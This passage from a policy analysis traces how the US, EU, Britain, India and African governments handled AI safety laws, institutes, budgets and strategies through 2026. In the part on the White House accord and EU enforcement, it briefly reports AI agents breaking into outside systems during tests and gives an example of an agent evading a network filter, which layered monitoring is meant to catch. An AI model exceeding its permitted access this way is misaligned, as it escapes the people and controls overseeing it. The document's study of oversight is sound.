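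Crowding could still be to blame. Governments may be able to handle three aims at once but not five or seven. Or the company commitments may have escaped crowding because officials could negotiate them directly with 16 companies while the leaders worked on something else. Seoul also had advantages unrelated to the number of themes. It came only six months after Bletchley, Britain was co-chair, and three of the leading companies had already written the kind of framework that the others promised to produce.

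These replies are plausible, but accepting either one means giving up the simple argument that a broad agenda weakens safety agreements. If officials can protect a safety agreement by negotiating it separately, a broad agenda doesn't have to weaken it. If timing and the host made the difference, the number of themes may have mattered very little.

The Seoul summit also gives some support to the view that the number of participants matters more than the number of aims, because it covered more themes while its leaders' session stayed small. But it is a single case, and the strongest commitments came from companies, whose number did not depend on how many governments attended.

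The declarations also can't show where governments continued their safety work after they stopped writing about it at summits. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had already described an "increasingly crowded landscape" of AI governance initiatives. In the Paris statement, governments reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. Some of the work that disappeared from the summits may have moved to these UN bodies, to AI safety institutes, or into national law.

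## Safety laws and safety institutes in the United States, the European Union and Britain

National laws and AI safety institutes give a more mixed picture than the summit texts. After the start of 2025, officials in the United States, the European Union and Britain each weakened, postponed or renamed a law or institute, usually in the name of growth. All three also added new measures, often to address a different kind of harm from the one they had stopped addressing.

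### What Washington repealed and renamed

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed federal agencies to pursue "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. These agreements had no legal force, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). A month later the department proposed the rule described in TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to report on the safety of their systems, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

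Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. The new order uses the word "safe" only once, when it cites the title of Biden's order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justifies the change by saying that Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

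The wording of US policy changed completely under Trump, but the loss of legal force was smaller, because he mostly prevented binding duties that had not yet taken effect. The rule that would have made regular reporting compulsory was still a draft, and Government Technology reported that some experts had thought Biden's order too weak.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre was to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome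 and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Commentators immediately disagreed about how much the change mattered. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's tasks partly support both views. It kept the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk but gained a duty to protect the industry whose products it tests.

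CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. Flat funding means less testing for each new ability as models improve.

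The centre also had little influence. Transformer reports that the White House removed its newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Neither the federal government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on the centre's findings.

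In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributes the administration's new interest in testing models before release to Mythos's ability to find security flaws. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, officials for a time discussed requiring government clearance for some frontier models, an idea the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the approval of medicines.

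Export controls constrain a company more than any summit promise does. But according to Transformer, the decision on Mythos and Fable resulted from a contest among people with access to the president, and the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it. A company can't design its next model to meet a standard that depends on who wins such a contest.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

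1. Staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that it doesn't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

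If an agent in training gets around a network filter and reaches an outside website, the monitoring staff should notice and stop the run. If they miss it, the internal team or the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make managers repair the fault before training resumes.

The companies choose their own auditors, however, and the accord contains no common testing method. It goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside audits, but none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. The companies at Seoul had promised to define such a level for themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology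 evolves, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, refers to the technology's "limitless opportunities". It made official language more promotional on the same day that Trump endorsed the most detailed federal safety commitments of his term.

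Firmer demands followed in October. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* gives its stated aims as keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests. Within a week, the group declared that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that nobody had explained how the government would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. Later that month, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the group was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

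By then the testing centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence or leave the centre with less expertise.

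### The states and the attempt to override them

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to deal with a present harm, discrimination at work.

| State law | In force from | Whom it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
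| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect employees who raise concerns | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
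| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Employers | Tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring and promotion; avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | Remedies under the state's Human Rights Act |

The frontier AI laws in California and New York are weaker than the bills that preceded them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that removed the ban and cut the fines. The original bills were devoted to safety, so a crowded agenda can't easily explain the dilution.

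Even so, the surviving duties are enforceable. California can penalize a company for ignoring its published plan, whereas breaking a Seoul framework risks only embarrassment. But the penalties are small for large developers. At $1 million per violation, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would need 100 violations to lose 1% of it.

Federal officials tried to stop state AI laws. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz sought to bar states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Another attempt to attach the proposal to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some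 federal broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. In *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House justified the order as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

The White House followed with a framework for Congress in March 2026. It would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the framework, saying that 50 sets of rules would "stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (WTOP News, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

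Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three federal moves against state AI laws: an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. None became a statute, and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an order alone can't block the states. But even without legal force, the pressure may have influenced Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024, largely about discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado also had its own reasons to reconsider, including business opposition, so the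 suits don't fully explain the change.

Federal override could also have strengthened safety if Congress had replaced the state laws with strong enough rules of its own. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a bill that would freeze state rules on AI development for three years. In return, the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $300 million over three years for the testing centre. The draft is an example of issue linkage within one country, because companies would get a single national rule, which they say helps growth, and supporters of regulation would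 get stronger audits than any state had imposed on frontier developers when SB 53 passed.

Under the bargain, the audit duties would expire after three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California and New York require of developers.

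In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not accepted the changes. The changes would favor safety advocates over companies that want a single national rule. By early December Congress had passed neither version.

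### Europe delayed one kind of safety duty and began enforcing another

The European Union, by contrast, already had a comprehensive law. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. The two sets of duties most relevant here protect people from different harms.

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping to run a medical device. A supplier has to identify risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow a person to oversee the system. If a hiring tool consistently ranks women lower, these duties should expose the problem before an employer relies on the tool. Another set covers general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost anything. Suppliers of the most powerful models have extra duties because a failure could cause harm across the Union.

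The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it explicitly cited competitiveness, presenting the package as simplification that would let companies spend less time on paperwork and more on innovation. It also had the practical problem that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and many national authorities were not ready. A maker of hiring software would have had a legal duty to use suitable data but no agreed way to show that its data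 were suitable.

The original proposal's design helps to separate these motives. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. That looks like a response to the missing standards. But the same proposal extended lighter paperwork from small firms to somewhat larger ones, which late standards can't explain. Competitiveness was therefore an aim of the package, though even a Commission that cared only about safety would have found the delay hard to avoid. A more safety-minded Commission might have put more pressure on the standards bodies, or kept the duties that need no technical standard.

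In February 2025 the European Commission also announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation, saying that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Opponents had argued that the directive would burden companies, so concern about growth probably influenced this decision too.

The duties for developers of the most powerful models kept to their original timetable. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, including by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Many leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability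 on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, which, unlike the Californian penalty, is large enough to influence how the company plans a release. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine matters only if officials are willing to use it against companies that the US government wants to protect.

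The Commission has shown little interest in going beyond the AI Act. In October 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI that can carry out cyberattacks. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, CNA reported. The Act may provide enough powers on paper, but it was written before AI agents began breaking into outside systems during tests, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only about ten weeks.

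Europe thus delayed protection against present harm and began to enforce protection against large-scale harm from frontier models.

### Britain's institute grew while its bill failed to appear

Britain never passed a law on frontier models. Its government could show its priorities in other ways, mainly through funding and expertise, and its official language turned towards growth first.

In January 2025 British ministers adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations include a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and special zones for data centres. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, as writing that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". The plan also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, though Kyle's wording could be read as treating safety as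 a job already done.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change partly as a way to support economic growth. Britain, like the United States, kept its tests for catastrophic risk and dropped its work on bias.

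The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. By its own count it had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and by 2025 it had more than 100. An Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the American centre's allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer gives a similar figure, putting the British budget at almost six times the American centre's $15 million, which includes the American loan. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

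According to Transformer, the safety documents that accompanied GPT-5.6 and the Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by testers at the British institute and none found by the American centre. The administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so it may have found some that were not listed.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a senior official who said Washington wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift. Either way, the two governments disagreed about who should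 test first, and neither proposed less testing.

The Telegraph reported on October 11th that Washington had reversed the request that month (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not list all of them. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

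Narayan, asked whether the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so a foreign government or a developer can end its access without breaking British law. A frontier AI bill could have required testing for any model sold in Britain, although a developer might then have chosen not to sell its model there.

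The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a draft bill expected by the end of 2024 didn't appear, and neither did a consultation promised for autumn 2025. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers were putting off a short bill about powerful models in favour of a comprehensive one that would also cover copyright, but they have introduced neither bill.

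That change of plan is one of the most direct examples of crowding in the three jurisdictions, because a narrow safety bill had to wait for a separate and bitter dispute over copyright to be settled. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) also blames "competing priorities" for the delay, but it argues for a ban on superintelligence and doesn't identify the priorities. Ministers may also have preferred to wait, since they could have introduced the short bill and left copyright for later.

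In September 2026 the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit AI able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the British authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get far.

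The British government changed how it talked about AI faster than it changed its plans for legislation. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The same article reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his announcement. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point". The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July.

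Burnham's plans, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include chairing a Cabinet committee on AI and having the institute draft international standards. The Budget added £500 million, split between testing frontier AI models, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only bill he promised to pass covers cybersecurity. It will require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it places no comparable duty on a developer whose model carries out the attack.

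### Where safety fell, and what pushed it

The five measures give different answers in each place by early December 2026, and some moved in both directions within two years.

| Measure | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in official texts | Safety gave way to dominance in 2025 and partly returned in late 2026 | More emphasis on simplification and competitiveness | Growth led in 2025, human control of AI in late 2026 |
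| Specific commitments | Testing agreements, then the voluntary accord | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Frontier bill promised in 2024 and not delivered |
| Money and staff | $10 million a year for the testing centre, plus a loan | About 125 staff in the Commission's AI Office in 2025, only some working on safety | Roughly $80 million a year for the institute, with new money in the 2026 Budget |
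| Institutions and remits | Centre renamed twice and often sidelined | Commission able to enforce frontier duties since August 2026 | Institute renamed and enlarged, with no legal right to test |
| Binding law | State laws in force or coming; Colorado's weakened; no federal frontier statute | Frontier duties enforceable; high-risk duties delayed by 12 to 16 months | No frontier law |

The US and British governments clearly put less emphasis on safety in their rhetoric during 2025. But binding rules on frontier models were stronger at the end of 2026 than two years earlier, because California's law and the European duties had taken effect and New York's law was about to. These rules may not have strengthened as fast as the models advanced. Binding rules on present harms weakened or stalled, as Colorado rewrote its law and Europe postponed duties. Governments did almost the reverse at the summits,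 where they stopped writing about catastrophic risk and wrote more about access and everyday uses.

Growth was the reason officials gave most often for weakening or delaying safety measures. In the United States, competition with China was a close second. Officials almost never said they were doing so to promote inclusion. If anything, inclusion was weakened along with safety. In his 2025 order, Trump demanded AI free from "engineered social agendas", Kyle removed bias from the British institute's focus, and the duties that Europe delayed would have protected job applicants and borrowers from unfair treatment. The federal money that Trump threatened to withhold from states with AI laws comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which Congress created to bring internet access to places without it.

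California's SB 53 addresses both safety and inclusion. It places duties on frontier developers and sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research. The plan does not weaken the developers' reporting duties, and it gave universities and smaller firms something to gain from a safety bill.

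## Safety in the AI strategies and budgets of India and African countries

India and most African governments with an AI strategy openly put development first. If growth and inclusion goals crowd out safety, the effect should be easiest to find in these countries. Two studies from 2026 compare national strategies, and India publishes a budget breakdown for its main AI programme.

### Thirteen African strategies

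Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They rated each strategy on four dimensions:

- Tone: enthusiastic if it treats AI as an opportunity, instrumental if it treats AI as a tool that needs managing, and cautious if it treats AI as something that calls for restraint.
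- Development emphasis: how far it presents AI as a driver of economic change and better public services.
- Safety: how prominent risk, ethics and governance are.
- Depth: how specific it is about who will implement, monitor and enforce the plan.

All 14 strategies got the top rating for development. The safety ratings varied widely.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
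|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
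| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not rated |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not rated |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments see AI first as a development opportunity and generally treat risk as secondary. The risks these governments discuss are mostly near-term, such as disinformation, privacy breaches, bias, cybercrime and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of what they call structural risks, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people.

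The line between the two groups is hard to draw. Kenya's strategy lists "platform power" and "data colonialism" as challenges, and both sound like concentrations of power, yet Iluobe and Selvan cite Kenya as an example of attention to near-term risk. They acknowledge that the pattern also has a practical reason. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Politicians are often victims of deepfakes themselves, whereas no African parliament can regulate a Californian AI laboratory on its own.

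The table can't show whether development goals reduce the emphasis on safety, because every country rated High for development emphasis, leaving no lower ratings to compare. But Nigeria and Morocco also rated High for safety, so a strategy can strongly emphasize both. A lack of detail doesn't explain the Low safety ratings, since five of the six countries that received them got the top rating for depth. Those five governments had written specific plans, mostly about other subjects.

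Three of the four strategies with an enthusiastic tone rated Low on safety, and neither of the two cautious ones did. Tone is less informative than this difference suggests, because it partly measures the same thing as safety. A strategy counts as cautious if it treats AI as needing restraint.

Of the nine countries with ratings for both their strategy and their speeches, safety rated lower in the speeches in four, higher in one, and the same in four. Ethiopia had the largest drop, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "Our slumber worries me more than AI". These results roughly fit the argument about scarce attention, since a strategy has room for a chapter on risk and a leader's speech may have room for three points. But officials may also put safety in a strategy because foreign partners expect it, even if no minister cares much about it.

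### What coding a document leaves out

Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge several limits. Strategies tend to promise more than governments can deliver, they looked only at speeches mainly about AI, and language problems kept some material out. They report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ratings, which matters because the difference between Medium and Medium-high is a judgement. Their ratings also cover only one point in time, so a Low could mean that safety fell or that it was always low.

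In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft AI policy that proposed a national AI safety institute, a regulator and an ombudsperson. The minister withdrew it just over two weeks later because its reference list contained fictitious sources. Anyone who used the draft to assess South Africa in the meantime would have credited the country with strong safety institutions that did not exist.

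Iluobe and Selvan also argue that African governments neglect safety partly because they believe it conflicts with innovation, a trade-off the two call "largely artificial". They may be right, but their evidence shows what governments emphasise and doesn't measure what a safety programme would cost or what growth it might delay. A ministry with three AI specialists does face a trade-off in staff time, even if there is none across the economy as a whole.

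### Seventy-four strategies worldwide

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) cover many more countries in less depth. They searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. After excluding those that were not public or not in English, they coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones, counting updated editions as separate documents.

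The contents of the strategies were sorted into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect). Each element was then scored 1 if it appeared in a strategy and 0 if it did not.

| Element | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Build national capacity | 61 | 82% |
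| Become an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Build capacity through skills | 49 | 66% |
| Human diversity and inclusion, as a principle | Fewer than 35 | Less than half |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Nearly all the strategies therefore include growth goals, but the share with inclusion goals depends on how inclusion is defined. Fewer than half include commitments to diversity and inclusion, but two-thirds include plans to build skills, which can also widen access to AI.

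Safety has no row in the table because Faveri and Bhasin give no count for it in their text. Their codebook has three relevant entries: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Counts of these entries would be hard to use anyway, because each combines safety with something else and none separates a biased hiring tool from a model that helps make a weapon. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that researchers could add AI safety frameworks to the codebook. The 92% for ethics is a poor substitute for a safety count, because it includes privacy, transparency and trust. Faveri and Bhasin also warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments.

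The study therefore cannot show whether strategies that name more goals contain less about safety. Better counts alone would not fix this, because a score of 1 can mean a sentence or a chapter on safety. In a hypothetical case, country A publishes a 20-page strategy with three goals and two pages on safety, and country B publishes a 100-page strategy with nine goals and five pages on safety. Both score 1, although B has more pages on safety and A devotes a larger share of its strategy to it (10% against 5%). Because longer documents tend to mention more of everything, a simple comparison might even suggest that naming more goals leads to more attention to safety.

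To test the crowding claim, a researcher would need to measure how much space and how many specific commitments each strategy gives to safety, then compare strategies of similar length with different numbers of goals. A good starting point would be the spreadsheet into which Faveri and Bhasin copied the passages that supported each code.

African strategies are also not statistically independent of one another. Faveri and Bhasin found that they follow the African Union's priorities more closely than EU members' strategies follow the EU's or Nordic and Baltic countries' strategies follow their region's. They suggest that governments with little policy capacity used the continental strategy as a template. Thirteen development-first strategies may therefore reflect far fewer than 13 separate decisions. But the template doesn't explain the six Low ratings on safety. Iluobe and Selvan rated the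 African Union's strategy Medium-high on safety, so those six countries either left out its safety content or wrote their strategies without using the template.

### One-fifth of one percent

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), breaks down this budget.

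| Component | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to build Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The IndiaAI Mission allocates ₹20.46 crore of its ₹10,371.92 crore budget, or about 0.2%, to safe and trusted AI. Computing gets 223 times as much and start-ups 95 times as much. The safety allocation is roughly $2.5 million over five years, about a quarter of what the American testing centre receives in one year.

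Safety's small share of the budget need not mean it is a low priority, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. Half of India's safety allocation would pay to run more than 100 chips continuously for a year, even at 100 rupees per chip per hour, which is slightly more than the subsidised rate. The other half could pay researchers.

The price of chips can explain why the Mission budgets more for computing than for safety, but it can't fully explain why safety gets so little. It is a much weaker explanation for skills, which get 43 times as much as safety even though that money also goes largely to people and teaching rather than hardware. The Mission also sets aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safe and trusted AI. The Indian government may have thought that this small sum was enough.

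By December 2024 the ministry had selected eight projects to fund, on subjects such as removing bias from healthcare systems, protecting privacy, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. Most deal with present harm. One is on machine unlearning, which developers can use to make a trained model forget personal data and perhaps dangerous knowledge. None of the eight titles mentions testing whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control.

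Other Indian bodies also do safety work that the Mission's budget does not include. Mint's *AI governance*, an opinion piece from November 2026, lists the central bank's draft rules on the risks of financial models and new duties for online platforms on deepfakes. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* reported that in October the telecoms regulator proposed requiring phone companies to report serious AI failures, including those in AI bought from suppliers. Such rules can protect people at little cost to the AI budget, though they too mostly address present harm.

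### Innovation over restraint

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released in November, describe technical progress and the reduction of risk as "two seemingly competing but in fact complementary interests", but they openly rank innovation above restraint. The third of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", while safety shares the seventh with resilience and sustainability.

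The third principle is worded more mildly than its title. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint "all other things being equal". Read literally, this applies only when the options are otherwise equal. A hospital choosing between two equally safe diagnostic tools, for example, should take the more innovative one. But officials rarely know that two options are equally safe, and when they are unsure, a principle like this gives them a reason to favour innovation.

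The India AI Governance Guidelines recommend a national database of AI incidents, a risk assessment framework suited to India, and mandatory human oversight to reduce the risk of losing control of AI in critical sectors. They schedule a working incident database for the medium term and new laws for the long term. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025) notes that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation.

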